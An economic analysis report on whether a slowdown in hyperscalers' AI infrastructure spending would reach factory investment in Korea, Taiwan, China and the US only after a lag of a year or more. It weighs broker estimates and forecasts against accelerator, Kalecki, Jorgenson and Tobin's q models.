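# Why a slowdown in AI infrastructure spending may reach domestic industrial investment only a year or more later

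## How AI spending leads to investment in factories

AI infrastructure spending goes to data centres and the chips, servers, networks and power equipment in them. Most of the money comes from the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies: Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and, in most counts, Oracle. Much of the equipment comes from factories in Taiwan, Korea and China. When the hyperscalers spend less, their suppliers' exports may weaken within months. The suppliers' spending on their own plants may not fall for a year or more (one Chinese estimate of the delay is about a year), because firms tend to finish factories they have started. This later effect is on domestic industrial investment, which is spending by firms in a country on factories, machinery and production equipment there.

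The delay is not certain. Suppliers might cancel their orders for machines as soon as demand for their own products weakens, which would bring the effect forward. AI might also account for only a small share of a country's factory investment, in which case the effect would be small whenever it came.

Korea is more exposed to a slowdown in AI spending than most countries. *美 성장 39% 떠받친 AI 투자…증가 폭 조정은 불가피* (김, 2026) reports that the AI chip boom has lifted the country's exports to $1 trillion, and *Doubts on AI investment to test Korean economy* (Nam, 2026) reports that semiconductors made up 49% of its October exports. In November, the Korea Development Institute, a state think tank, judged that sectors tied to AI infrastructure were leading the country's growth, but that the extra income from chips had not spread to households at large, according to *KDI "AI 인프라 투자 중심으로 양호한 성장…가계 전반 확산은 안돼"*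 (서, 2026).

In an economy like that, factory investment that continues for a year after exports slump is a useful cushion. But it could also lead a finance ministry to conclude that the damage was limited, when part of it had yet to arrive.

### From a data-centre budget to a factory

Hyperscalers spend part of their AI budgets on factory-made goods. Alphabet, Google's parent, told investors that about 65% of its technical spending in the third quarter of 2026 went to servers and networking equipment, which are made in factories, and 35% to data centres (quoted in Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). Some of the data-centre spending also reaches factories, through purchases of transformers, generators and cooling plant, but much of it pays for local construction.

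The hyperscaler then orders servers, and the server maker orders processors, memory and circuit boards. Companies make these commitments well before the spending appears in their accounts. Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, more than four times what it plans to spend in all of 2026, though those commitments also cover inventory and energy.

A chipmaker first responds to a new order by running any idle production lines harder. If it has none, it makes customers wait or charges more. Memory makers are now in that position. Nam reports that Samsung Electronics and SK hynix say they have sold all their high-bandwidth memory (stacked chips that feed data to an AI processor) through at least 2027.

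Only after that does the chipmaker decide whether to expand, and here the question changes. Today's orders matter less than the orders the firm expects in the years when a new plant would be running. Economists' simplest rule for this decision is the accelerator, the principle that investment in capacity depends on the change in demand and not on its level:

investment in new capacity = *v* × (this year's demand − last year's demand)

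Here *v* is the cost of the plant needed to produce one more dollar of output a year. A supplier whose sales are still growing, but by fewer dollars than the year before, needs less new plant than the year before. Factory investment could therefore fall when growth in data-centre spending slows, even if the spending itself is still rising. The rule is crude because it leaves out the replacement of worn-out machines and firms that are still catching up with old orders and, most importantly, because it assumes that investment responds to sales without delay.

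A Korean chipmaker that decides to expand orders a building and the tools to fill it. Many of the tools come from abroad, mainly from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States, so the orders soon add to those countries' exports.

The last step is the entry in national statistics. Korea counts the machines as facility investment, the category for business spending on machinery and transport equipment, and the building as construction. Statisticians generally record a building as the work proceeds but a machine when the buyer takes ownership, which explains some of the delay. A machine ordered in 2026 and delivered in 2027 adds to investment in 2027, regardless of how demand has changed in between.

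At a briefing in November, the Korea Institute for International Economic Policy (KIEP), a government-funded research body, described how a fall in spending would pass through the same chain. In the sequence reported by 김 (2026) in *KIEP "세계경제 'AI 원툴'…수익성 시험대 오르면 韓 직격탄"*, American capital spending weakens first, and then orders for high-bandwidth memory, AI servers and advanced chips decline. Export volumes fall in Korea, Taiwan and other Asian suppliers, prices follow, and then the suppliers' own investment may shrink. Yoon Sang-ha, who heads KIEP's work on international macroeconomics, thought a sharp drop in Korean exports in 2027 unlikely because contracts already cover the volumes. He also said that the gains from chip exports take a long time to spread through the domestic economy, and that chipmakers' investment now creates far fewer jobs than it used to.

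KIEP's sequence puts investment last, which fits the case for a delay. But KIEP is reasoning about a mechanism and gives no time frame, so investment could come last and still follow quickly.

### Exports, production and investment are different things

People who say that an AI slowdown will "hit Korea" or "hit Taiwan" may mean that it will reduce suppliers' exports, their production or their investment. Exports are the value of goods that cross the border, which is volume times price. Production is the quantity that factories turn out, and investment is spending on new plant and machines. This report is about the effect on investment.

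Exports, production and investment can move in different directions in the same quarter. Suppose a memory maker loses some of its server orders and cuts prices to keep its production lines full. The value of its exports falls but its production doesn't, and its investment may even rise because tools it ordered a year ago are now arriving. If it instead holds its prices and stores the unsold chips, its exports drop at once, but its production drops only when the warehouse is full.

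Most of the available numbers concern exports. According to World Trade Organization figures cited by KIEP, trade in AI-related goods rose 67% by value in the first half of 2026, accounting for 47% of the growth in all goods trade. Korea's goods exports rose 48.3% over the same period, the fastest among the major countries that KIEP compared. *世界経済を支える米AI投資* (2026), from the Japanese research institute Mizuho (みずほ総合研究所), likewise traces the boom from the United States to the rest of the world through American imports. This is good evidence that a cut in data-centre budgets would reach Asian exporters, but trade figures don't show how much factory building the exporters would then give up, or when.

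GDP forecasts combine the effects on exports and factory investment. In *Stocks will tumble much further as AI investment will slow next year*, Ma (2026) reports that Vicky Redwood of Capital Economics, a forecasting firm, expects slower growth in AI investment to take about 3 percentage points off Taiwan's GDP growth in 2027 and 1 point off Korea's, with a further drag in 2028. The loss begins in the same year as the slowdown, but lower exports alone could cause all of it, so the forecast is consistent with factory investment falling later.

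The United States is a separate case because it is the buyer. The servers and data centres that the hyperscalers install there count as American business investment, so a cut in their budgets lowers the recorded total almost immediately. That initial fall is in AI infrastructure spending itself. Domestic industrial investment, such as chip plants in Arizona and transformer factories, is at the far end of the supply chain, as Korean plants are. A chart of total American business investment combines the two and will make the effect on factories look faster than it is.

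### Two kinds of weakening and two kinds of lag

Spending still rises in a growth slowdown, only more slowly, whereas a fall in level means that spending is lower than the year before. If hyperscalers spend $800 billion one year, $1,000 billion the next and $1,050 billion in the third, growth has slowed from 25% to 5%, but spending has still risen. If they instead spend $900 billion in the third year, the level has fallen, although it is still above the first year's.

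The Bank of Korea's monetary policy report of September 2026 placed the peak in global AI investment growth in 2026. It also cited the main forecasters' view that investment would keep expanding for a considerable time, as reported by 홍 (2026) in *AI 투자 증가세 올해 정점*.

There is a similar ambiguity in the word "delay". The turning-point lag is the time between the peak of one series, such as orders, and the peak of another, such as investment. The response lag is the time until a given share of the full effect of a change has appeared. An invented example shows how far apart they can be:

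| Quarter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Orders to the supplier | 100 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Supplier's own investment | 48 | 50 | 49 | 48 | 46 | 43 | 40 | 40 |

Orders peak in quarter 1 and investment peaks in quarter 2, so the turning-point lag is one quarter. If investment would have stayed at 50 without the drop in orders, the full effect is a loss of 10. The loss is only 4 in quarter 5 but reaches 7 in quarter 6, passing the halfway mark. Counted from the drop in orders in quarter 2, the response lag for half the effect is therefore four quarters. Economists could correctly say either that this supplier's investment turned almost at once or that the effect took a year, depending on which lag they measured.

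The opposite disagreement is also possible. A firm might plan to invest 60, 70 and 80 over three years but, after its orders slow, invest 55, 56 and 57. Its investment never peaks, so there is no turning-point lag to measure, but it is already 5 below plan in the first year and 14 below in the second. Several AI spending forecasts for 2027 and 2028 show a slowdown but no fall, so an observer waiting for factory investment to peak might wait for years and miss an effect that was there from the start.

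Peaks are much easier to work with than the response lag because they are visible on a chart. Measuring the lag requires estimating what firms would have invested if AI spending had not changed, which statistics don't show.

### The size of the boom and the forecasts for 2027 and 2028

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier, by Fitzgerald's count. Their guidance for the full year adds up to between $720 billion and $740 billion:

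| Company | Guidance for 2026, given in January | Guidance for 2026, given in October |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |

Microsoft's October spending figure was $5 billion lower than its July one. The company blamed outside providers for delivering capacity late, and its finance chief, Amy Hood, said that demand still exceeded supply, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026). Spending can dip because suppliers are too busy or because customers have lost interest, and a chipmaker considering a new plant would draw opposite conclusions from the two.

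Estimates of AI spending differ mainly in what they include. Goldman Sachs estimates AI investment in 2026 at around $1 trillion worldwide and just under $600 billion in the United States. It puts the worldwide total since 2022 at $1.8 trillion, so 2026 accounts for more than half. The American hyperscalers' capital spending, at about $794 billion, lies between the two annual figures. According to a summary of the Goldman research by Webull, an online broker, the hyperscalers' total leaves out roughly $200 billion spent by other companies around the world and includes a similar amount that the hyperscalers spend outside the United States. The worldwide figure is the better guide to demand for a supplier in Taiwan or Korea, and the hyperscalers' total overstates investment in the American economy.

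Nearly everyone expects more spending in 2027, but forecasters disagree about 2028. Amazon has said that it will spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Alphabet expects a significant increase. The rating agency Moody's projects that six hyperscalers will spend over $1 trillion that year (Lee, 2026, *Samsung Electronics, SK hynix to maintain strong earnings*).

The Swiss bank UBS expected in July that hyperscalers' spending would rise 76% in 2026 to $673 billion, then 25% in 2027 and 6% in 2028, according to a Reuters story in Read, *Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth*. Companies have since guided above the 2026 figure, so the levels are out of date, but the pattern of slowing growth is still useful. In dollars, UBS expected spending to increase by about $291 billion in 2026, $168 billion in 2027 and $50 billion in 2028. If investment in new capacity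 were proportional to those increases, as in the accelerator model, it would fall 42% in 2027 and another 70% in 2028, even though hyperscalers' spending would still be rising. Factory investment is unlikely to follow that path, especially while memory makers are sold out, but the calculation shows why suppliers have reason to worry long before their customers start cutting.

Goldman also forecasts that growth in AI investment will slow without investment falling, but later, in 2028. It expects AI investment to rise from 1.8% of American GDP in 2026 to 2.5% in 2027 and 2.8% in 2028. As a share of world GDP, it expects a rise from 0.9% to 1.3% and then 1.4% over the same years.

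Redwood is more pessimistic and expects AI investment to grow more slowly in 2027 and then fall by around 10% in 2028, because the hyperscalers' AI revenue from outside customers would have to grow tenfold by 2030 to justify the spending that others expect. Even so, a 10% fall from $1 trillion would leave $900 billion, more than Ma's figure of about $800 billion for 2026. Suppliers would have plenty of work for their existing factories and little reason to build more. Redwood also acknowledges that the hyperscalers might spread any decline over several years.

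The Hyundai Research Institute, a private Korean think tank, published a forecast of AI capital spending on November 15. 财闻's *美国AI投资热潮或于2028年前后调整，韩国经济需提前应对* (2026) reports that the institute projects spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle of $789.6 billion in 2026 and $1,307.9 billion in 2029, with growth through 2027 and an adjustment around 2028, when companies may postpone projects and scale back new ones. The institute expects the adjustment even if demand for AI keeps growing, and attributes it more to financing, regulation and power shortages than to demand, according to 이데일리's *"AI 투자 붐, 2028년 전후 고비"…빅테크 잉여현금 1년 새 84% 급감* (2026). By its figures, companies have not yet broken ground on 70% of the data-centre capacity announced in the United States, which suggests they could easily postpone projects.

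"Adjustment" could mean either slower growth in spending or a fall in its level. Hyundai's two endpoints imply average growth of about 18% a year. If spending reaches $1 trillion in 2027, as Moody's and others expect, it could reach the 2029 figure by growing 14% a year, or by dipping in 2028 and then rebounding strongly. These two paths would affect a Korean toolmaker very differently.

The forecasts also differ on when the slowdown begins. In UBS's forecast, spending growth slows sharply in 2027, so a one-year delay would bring the effect on suppliers' factory investment in 2028. In Redwood's, spending itself falls in 2028, and the same delay would bring the effect in 2029. If Hyundai is right, hyperscalers will by then be spending about two-thirds more than they did in 2026, and chipmakers could receive new orders before the earlier weakness in spending has affected their factory construction.

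## The case for a delay of a year or more

The most specific estimate of the delay comes from a Chinese broker, which says overseas AI spending leads China's exports by about one quarter and investment inside China by about one year (*海外AI资本开支增速放缓 出口承压但产业链投资仍有缓冲*, a digest of the broker's note published by the financial news site 中财网 on September 21, 2026). The broker therefore expects the heavy spending of 2026 to still support expansion along China's AI supply chain in 2027, even though exports will already be slowing.

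The analysts expect overseas spending to grow more slowly because financing costs more, data centres are running into physical limits and AI safety governance is tightening. Makers of optical modules, servers and circuit boards, which depend most on exports, would come under pressure first. Factory investment would hold up for longer, partly because of China's own demand for computing and for local alternatives to foreign parts.

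The digest doesn't name the broker or give its data, sample period or method. The broker could be the investment bank CICC, whose July report, *AI链对增长的含义* (郑, 2026), traced the same path from overseas spending to Chinese exports and then to electronics factories. 中财网's *AI出口拉动GDP 1.1pct 投资链迎升温* (2026) summarised that report, also without naming the bank. But nothing links CICC directly to the September estimate. The one-year figure might be a measured lag or just an experienced analyst's judgement, so its credibility depends on how well it fits other evidence.

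### Which exports the estimate covers

The analysts estimate that each 10 points of growth in overseas AI spending adds about 2.8 points to the growth of AI-related exports. They also cite a consensus forecast that growth in spending by five American cloud companies will fall from 89.9% in 2026 to 38.6% in 2027. Together these give:

89.9 − 38.6 = 51.3 points less growth in spending

51.3 × 0.28 = 14.4 points less growth in AI-related exports

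The digest, however, puts the slowdown in "export growth" at about 10 points without specifying which exports it means. This matters because AI goods are only part of China's exports. *AI投资热潮助力出口大超预期 AI下半场资本如何布局？* (张, 2026) cites a Guosheng Securities estimate that exports of AI products rose 62.7% in the first nine months of 2026 and added 10.3 points to total export growth. Those two numbers imply AI products made up about 16% of exports a year earlier and about 22% now. *AI支撑中国出口到何时？* (Guojin Securities, 2026) puts the share at 21.5% in the first quarter.

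With a share of 22%, the possible readings are far apart:

| Reading | Slowdown in AI-related exports | Slowdown in all exports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The 2.8-point rule, applied directly | 14 points | 3 points |
| The 10 points cover AI-related exports | 10 points | 2 points |
| The 10 points cover all exports | 45 points | 10 points |

If the 10 points refer to all exports, the slowdown would cancel nearly the whole contribution of AI goods in 2026, even though hyperscalers are still increasing their spending by 38.6% that year. The analysts' own rule can't produce a slowdown that large. They probably mean AI-related exports, but then it is odd that they add that growth will stay positive, because exports of these goods have been growing by more than 60%.

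The one-quarter lead may explain why the analysts arrive at 10 and not 14. Exports in 2027 would respond to spending from the last quarter of 2026 to the third quarter of 2027. Spending may still be growing at close to its fastest rate in the first of those quarters, so average growth over the period would fall by less than 51 points. A fall of about 36 points would give the analysts' answer, though this account of their method is a guess.

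A bigger problem is that the rule leaves most of the growth in AI-related exports unexplained. Under the rule, spending growth of 89.9% should add about 25 points to export growth, but actual growth was around 63%. Rising prices probably account for much of the rest. Guojin found that the value of China's chip exports in June was 122.7% higher than a year earlier, while the number of chips was 0.4% lower. It estimates that if price growth for chips and computers slowed by 10 points, total export growth would fall by 1.1 points. Analysts quoted in 中财网's *AI出口贡献近半增速 海外放缓但进口韧性凸显* (2026) don't expect memory prices to turn until after the second half of 2027. Export values could therefore stay high for several quarters after customers start ordering fewer chips, and the one-quarter lead would then be too short.

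The growth rates also make the slowdown look more abrupt than it would be for a supplier planning a factory. If the five cloud companies' spending in 2025 is set at 100, the consensus forecast is 190 in 2026 and 263 in 2027, so spending rises by 90 and then by 73. Under the simple accelerator with no delay, suppliers' investment in new capacity would fall by only 18% in 2027 (UBS's July forecast implied 42%). *美国AI资本开支* (Shenwan Hongyuan, 2026) cites a later consensus in which spending grows by 94% in 2026, 40% in 2027 and 10% in 2028. The yearly increase then shrinks by about 17% in 2027 and by a further 65% in 2028. Most of the fall in factory investment would therefore come in 2028 even if suppliers responded instantly, so strong investment in 2027 followed by weak investment in 2028 would not show that the delay is a year.

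### How much one boom can show

The AI boom has so far been almost entirely an upswing. If the broker's sample starts in 2023, it contains 14 quarters up to mid-2026, and a one-year lag leaves ten pairs of observations. If the analysts used year-on-year growth, those pairs contain less information than ten independent ones would, because consecutive figures share three of their four quarterly changes.

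The larger difficulty is that both series have been rising. Two series that rise in straight lines are perfectly correlated at any lag, so only changes in slope can identify the lag, and there have been few of them. Chinese exports were still growing by more than 35% a year in September and October, according to 张, so the slowdown that the broker forecasts can't yet be used as a test. Extending the sample further back would add weaker years for cloud spending, but AI servers and high-bandwidth memory were a much smaller part of the trade then.

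The lag on the way down also need not equal the lag on the way up. To add capacity, a firm has to choose a site, get permits, order tools and wait for them, but it can stop approving projects the same week it decides to cut back. After that, the delay depends only on how much of the work already started it chooses to finish. Evidence that Chinese suppliers took a year to expand after their customers did would help in estimating how long they need to build, but not how long they would go on building after orders fell.

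It is also unclear which delay the estimate measures. Comparing peaks would give the lag between turning points, while looking for the highest correlation would give something closer to an average response lag. If "about one year" is an average, some of the loss in investment would arrive well before the year was up.

### What Chinese investment data show so far

China's fixed-asset investment fell 5.7% in the first half of 2026 and 7.2% in the first nine months, according to official data reported by 孙 and 王 (2026) in *前三季度消费增1.1%、投资降7.2%*. The broker's claim that investment will be resilient can therefore only apply to the AI supply chain. But the national total isn't good evidence against a lag, because much of it is unrelated to electronics. EY's *中国经济半年报* (2026) attributes delays in traditional infrastructure projects to slower issuance of local government bonds, and economists interviewed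 by 孙 and 王 name property as one of the biggest drags on growth.

A better place to look is investment in the manufacture of computers, communications equipment and other electronics, the official category that contains most AI hardware suppliers. 郑 reports that AI exports helped investment there recover in early 2026, and estimates what both added to China's nominal GDP growth:

| Contribution to nominal GDP growth | 2025 | January–April 2026 |
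| --- | --- | --- |
| AI-related exports | 0.4 points | 1.1 points |
| Electronics investment that those exports induced | 0.06 points | 0.16 points |

Both contributions grew to about 2.7 times their earlier size over the same period. If investment lagged exports by a year, we would expect exports to jump first and investment to catch up later. This is some evidence for a shorter lag, but I wouldn't put much weight on it. It covers only two periods, and the constant ratio between the rows could come from the way CICC calculates the investment that exports bring about rather than from how firms behave.

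The same data could test the broker's view. If it is right, investment in electronics manufacturing should keep growing strongly in 2027 while AI exports slow, and weaken only in 2028. Even that result would have another possible explanation. Analysts quoted in 中财网's *AI扩张减速倒逼中美再平衡 中国内需修复成关键变量* (2026) also expect Chinese investment to improve in 2027, but they attribute this to government borrowing for infrastructure and AI.

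### Orders and projects already under way

Another argument for a delay rests on the work that companies have already committed to. Deloitte's *2026 global semiconductor industry outlook*, written around the turn of the year, argued that expectations for 2026 were unlikely to change because customers had already ordered the chips and builders were putting up the data centres. Deloitte called the numbers for the next 12 months "likely solid". It was much less sure about 2027 and 2028, when weak returns, power shortages, more efficient chips and models, or cheaper competing chips could reduce demand.

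Those 12 months are now nearly over. The argument still holds only because customers have kept placing orders. Korean memory makers, for example, have sold their high-bandwidth memory through at least 2027. If new orders stopped, the protection from existing orders would shrink with every month of deliveries.

Deloitte's case also concerns suppliers' sales more than their investment. A year of secure sales gives a chipmaker the cash to finish a factory but no reason to start another. Work on unfinished factories can sustain investment through a slump only if firms started enough of them during the boom. At the time, Deloitte expected memory makers to be cautious, with capital spending on DRAM, the main type of working memory, rising only 14% in 2026, to $61 billion.

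Stephen Brown, chief North America economist at Capital Economics, makes a similar argument about buildings. Data centres take so long to build that current projects could keep moving even if companies planned fewer new ones, which would spread any adjustment over time, according to EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026). Brown says this depends on continued growth in demand for AI services from businesses and households, which would give developers a reason to finish. Brown treats tighter financing and restrictions on data centres as separate risks. The conclusion applies to the American economy, and Brown's colleague Neil Shearing expects Taiwan and Korea to be affected more.

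Analysts at Shenwan Hongyuan, a Chinese broker, studied records of American data-centre projects from 2003 to 2025. They found that an average project took 11 months from plan to start of construction and another nine months to complete. Developers shelved a third of planned projects before starting them. If developers spend evenly during construction, as the analysts assumed, existing projects determine data-centre investment for about the next year, and new plans affect it only after that.

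As a simplified example, suppose developers stop planning new data centres today and every project takes the average time. Projects already planned keep starting at the usual rate for 11 months, so spending holds steady until then, before declining steadily to zero in month 20. Developers could bring the fall forward by shelving more of their plans, but when Shenwan Hongyuan's analysts varied the shelved share between 20% and 45%, growth in American AI investment still peaked around the end of 2026.

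Another broker, whose note is condensed in 中财网's *AI资本开支增速2026Q4见顶 但绝对规模支撑至2027上半年* (2026), agrees on the peak in growth and expects the level of spending to peak in the second quarter of 2027, at about $285 billion. The broker attributes the support until then to contracts already signed, not new demand. JPMorgan expects the boom to last longer, with quarterly spending close to flat by early 2028. Much of the money companies raise in 2027 will pay for projects in 2028, according to the bank's research, as reported in 央广网's *算力狂欢的“倒计时”* (2026). With the Chinese one-year lag, suppliers' investment would peak in the second quarter of 2028 on the broker's forecast and around early 2029 on JPMorgan's.

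That addition may overstate the delay. Brown and Shenwan Hongyuan describe the time between a hyperscaler's decision to build less and the fall in its spending. The Chinese estimate covers the time between that fall and the fall in suppliers' investment. But a supplier can react before the spending falls, because it can see new orders decline while it is still delivering old ones. Suppose a hyperscaler stops planning data centres in January 2027 and its spending holds steady until December. A server maker that notices the missing orders in spring can cancel its own expansion in summer, and its investment could then fall at about the same time as the hyperscaler's spending.

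### Aftalion, Kalecki and Jorgenson

Economists have studied the delay between ordering and receiving capital goods for more than a century. Albert Aftalion, a French economist, based a theory of business cycles on it in a 1913 book on crises of overproduction. He compared an economy to a cold room with a coal fire. The room stays cold for a while after someone lights the fire, so they keep adding coal, and by the time the room is warm, enough coal is burning to make it far too hot. In the same way, a shortage keeps prices high while new factories are being built, so firms order still more factories. When the factories open, output rises and prices collapse.

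This supports the idea of a delay, but makes the delay look less protective. Building the plants keeps investment up after demand has weakened, but once they open they add to supply, which lowers prices and gives firms less reason to invest.

The Polish economist Michał Kalecki turned the interval into equations in a 1935 paper, *A Macrodynamic Theory of Business Cycles*. Kalecki separated orders for capital goods from their production and their delivery:

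deliveries at time *t* = orders at time *t* − *θ*

production at time *t* = average orders between *t* − *θ* and *t*

Here *t* is the date and *θ* (theta) is the time it takes to make a capital good. If orders suddenly fall by a fifth, production declines gradually and is down by a fifth after *θ*. Deliveries don't change until *θ* has passed, and then they fall by a fifth all at once. In national statistics, investment in buildings roughly follows the production equation, and investment in machines roughly follows the delivery equation. Shenwan Hongyuan assumes that spending is even during construction, which is Kalecki's production equation applied to data centres.

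Kalecki used German data to estimate the interval at about six months for machinery and eight for buildings, and he set *θ* at 0.6 years. With that value, the full effect of a fall in orders would arrive in about seven months. The delay would reach a year or more only if the capital goods took longer to make, as chip plants do, or if firms were slow to reduce their orders.

Kalecki gave every project the same construction time. The American economist Dale Jorgenson allowed the times to vary, in work on investment that began to appear in 1963. In Jorgenson's model, investment today is a weighted sum of past changes in the amount of capital that firms want, plus replacement of what has worn out:

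*I*(*t*) = *w*₀ Δ*D*(*t*) + *w*₁ Δ*D*(*t* − 1) + *w*₂ Δ*D*(*t* − 2) + … + *δK*(*t* − 1)

*I*(*t*) is investment in year *t*. *D* is desired capital, the plant and machinery that firms would like to have, and Δ*D*(*t*) is its change in year *t*. The weights *w*₀, *w*₁, *w*₂, … are the shares of a desired expansion that firms complete in the same year, one year later, two years later and so on. They add up to 1. *K*(*t* − 1) is the capital in place at the end of the previous year, and *δ* (delta) is the fraction of it that wears out in a year.

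Desired capital has a formula of its own:

*D* = *α* × *p* × *Q* / *c*

*Q* is output, *p* is its price, and *α* measures how important capital is in production. The cost of using capital for a year, *c*, depends on the price of machines, interest rates, wear and taxes. A memory maker will therefore want less plant if it sells fewer chips, chip prices fall or borrowing becomes more expensive. If *c* and *p* don't change and firms complete every expansion within the year, Jorgenson's equation becomes the accelerator plus replacement.

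The length of the delay depends on the weights. In the invented example below, desired capital grows fastest in year 3 and more slowly afterwards, roughly following the pattern of UBS's forecast for 2026 to 2028. Slow builders complete 20% of an expansion in the year desired capital rises, 50% the next year and 30% the year after. Quick builders complete 60%, 30% and 10% over the same three years. The table leaves out replacement investment.

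| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change in desired capital | 20 | 40 | 100 | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Investment by slow builders | – | – | 46 | 74 | 64 | 32 |
| Investment by quick builders | – | – | 74 | 70 | 40 | 24 |

The slow builders' investment peaks in year 4, a year after growth in desired capital peaks, and is still higher in year 5 than in year 3. This illustrates the Chinese broker's argument, since the strong demand of year 3 supports investment in year 4. The quick builders face the same demand, but their investment peaks in year 3, with no delay.

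Jorgenson's equation treats the weights as fixed, which is a doubtful assumption in a slump. If firms stop half-built projects when demand falls, the weights change just when a forecaster is relying on them. The equation also spreads a cut in desired capital over as many years as an expansion, although a firm can abandon a factory faster than it can build one.

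## The case for a faster effect

A firm builds a factory for the demand it expects when the factory opens, whereas in Jorgenson's equation firms respond to changes in demand that have already happened. Today's orders are little help in deciding whether to build a memory plant that would open in 2029. Samsung and SK hynix will fill their 2027 orders from lines that already exist or are nearly finished. If their managers came to share Vicky Redwood's view that AI investment will fall in 2028, they would have good reason to stop approving plants now, even with every line still running at capacity.

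How late the effect arrives therefore depends on how much warning suppliers have:

delay = time from a supplier's decision to the change in its spending − warning time

Suppose suppliers' spending falls 12 months after they decide to build less. If the slowdown surprises them and they decide only when it arrives, their investment falls a year after it. If they decide a year ahead, investment falls at the same time as the slowdown, and if they decide 18 months ahead, it falls six months earlier. The Chinese broker's estimate of about a year would then describe suppliers who didn't see the slowdown coming, although UBS was already forecasting it in July.

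*The digital frontier*, by the consultancy Oxford Economics, attributes strong production and investment in this boom to current demand for computing power, not to firms anticipating future demand. If that is right, suppliers will keep building until current demand weakens. But the claim is hard to check during a shortage, because firms order the same machines whether they are short of capacity today or optimistic about 2029.

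### Investment can fall while AI spending rises

Suppliers might cut investment early even without foresight, because their need for new plant depends partly on how fast demand is growing. The American economist John Maurice Clark set out this principle, known as the accelerator, in 1917. He used the example of railways, which need to buy many more wagons when traffic is growing than when it is heavy but steady. The table below applies the principle to AI with invented figures, in billions of dollars. In this example, suppliers need $0.50 of new plant for each extra dollar of yearly demand, and a tenth of their existing plant wears out every year.

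| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI spending | 400 | 800 | 1,100 | 1,300 | 1,200 |
| Change from the year before | – | +400 | +300 | +200 | −100 |
| Suppliers' net investment | – | 200 | 150 | 100 | −50 |
| Replacement of worn-out plant | – | 20 | 40 | 55 | 65 |
| Suppliers' total investment | – | 220 | 190 | 155 | 15 |

Net investment halves between years 2 and 4, while AI spending rises by more than 60%. Suppliers' investment falls in year 3, the same year that growth in AI spending slows, so there is no lag between the two. The level of AI spending doesn't peak until year 4, two years after suppliers' investment does.

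Most of the loss still comes late. Total investment drops by 65 over years 3 and 4, then by 140 in year 5, when AI spending falls.

The accelerator also has a patchy record. The Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen tested it in 1938 and found it explained little of the detail of investment, with railway rolling stock as a possible exception. One problem is that firms often can't build as fast as the rule requires. If toolmakers could supply only 140 of new plant a year, the suppliers in the table would add 140 in each of years 2, 3 and 4 and still be 30 short of what they wanted. Their net investment would hold steady until AI spending fell. Memory makers, whose best product is sold out, are probably closer to this case than to the one in the table.

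A slowdown in percentage growth is also not enough to set the accelerator off, because the increase in dollars has to shrink. If spending grows at a rate *g* one year, the next year's increase is smaller only when growth drops below

*g* / (1 + *g*)

Spending by the big American cloud companies is growing by about 90% in 2026, so the threshold for 2027 is about 47%. The consensus forecasts of 39% or 40% are below it, but the companies' own plans may be above it. Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026), a post on an economics blog, cites figures from the economist Torsten Slok that show the companies plan to spend $500 billion more than in 2026. If all of that came in 2027, spending would grow by about 63%, and the accelerator would predict more factory investment that year, even though the growth rate had fallen by almost a third.

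By the same arithmetic, a "mild" slowdown looks less mild for some firms. Chetan Ahya, Morgan Stanley's chief Asia economist, thinks Asia would have no trouble if American AI spending in 2027 came to $1.2 trillion instead of the expected $1.4 trillion, according to *大摩首席经济学家* (2026), from 凤凰AI研究院, the research arm of a Chinese news site. If spending in 2026 is around $1 trillion, that difference halves the 2027 increase, from $400 billion to $200 billion. Ahya may well be right about the region's economy as a whole, but a firm that sells chipmaking tools would notice the smaller increase.

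### Share prices as a warning

Tobin's *q*, which the American economist James Tobin proposed in 1969, offers a way for investment to respond within weeks:

*q* = market value of a firm ÷ cost of replacing its assets

If investors value a chipmaker at $150 billion and its plants and other assets would cost $100 billion to replace, *q* is 1.5. Investors apparently expect each dollar of plant to earn more than a dollar in profit, so expansion should be worthwhile. When the share price drops, so does *q*, which suggests a lower return on new capacity. Share prices reflect investors' guesses about profits years ahead, so they can fall long before orders do.

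Capital Economics expects share prices to fall before AI investment does. The firm forecasts that the S&P 500 will end 2027 at 17% below its early October 2026 peak, as Ma reports, and that AI investment will not fall until 2028. If suppliers responded to share prices, they would cut back in 2027, a year before their customers.

Industrial shares have already fallen this autumn. *Industrials* (Yardeni, 2026) reports that the industrial companies in the S&P 500 were up 17.7% for the year in July, when investors favoured suppliers of equipment for the AI buildout, but only 8.2% by October 27, compared with 12.8% for the whole index. Yardeni attributes the decline to high borrowing costs, uncertain returns and doubts about whether there will be enough capital for everyone's AI plans. *Industrial Stocks Hammered As Election Results Trigger AI Backlash Selloff* (Scott, 2026) reports that shares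 in major industrial companies lost between roughly 6% and more than 11% on November 4, the day after the American elections. GE Vernova, which makes gas turbines, and Quanta Services, which builds power lines, were among those that fell most.

Orders went the other way. Economists watch core capital goods, meaning non-military equipment other than aircraft, as a guide to business spending:

| 2026 | Core capital-goods orders, change on the month | Change on the year |
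| --- | --- | --- |
| August | +1.6% | – |
| September | +0.8% (first reported as +0.5%) | +10.9% (first report) |
| October | +1.2% | +11.2% |

Core capital goods orders in October were about 3.6% above July's. This estimate combines the August figure and the first report for September, both from KSL's *AI investment boom drives core capital goods orders, shipments higher in September*, with later figures from 方 (2026), *美國10月核心資本財訂單增1.2% AI投資熱潮推升企業支出*. Orders for durable goods, a wider category, rose only 0.2% in October, when economists had expected 0.7% (trend.at, *Auftragseingang langlebiger Güter in den USA steigt*, 2026). However, aircraft orders make that total volatile.

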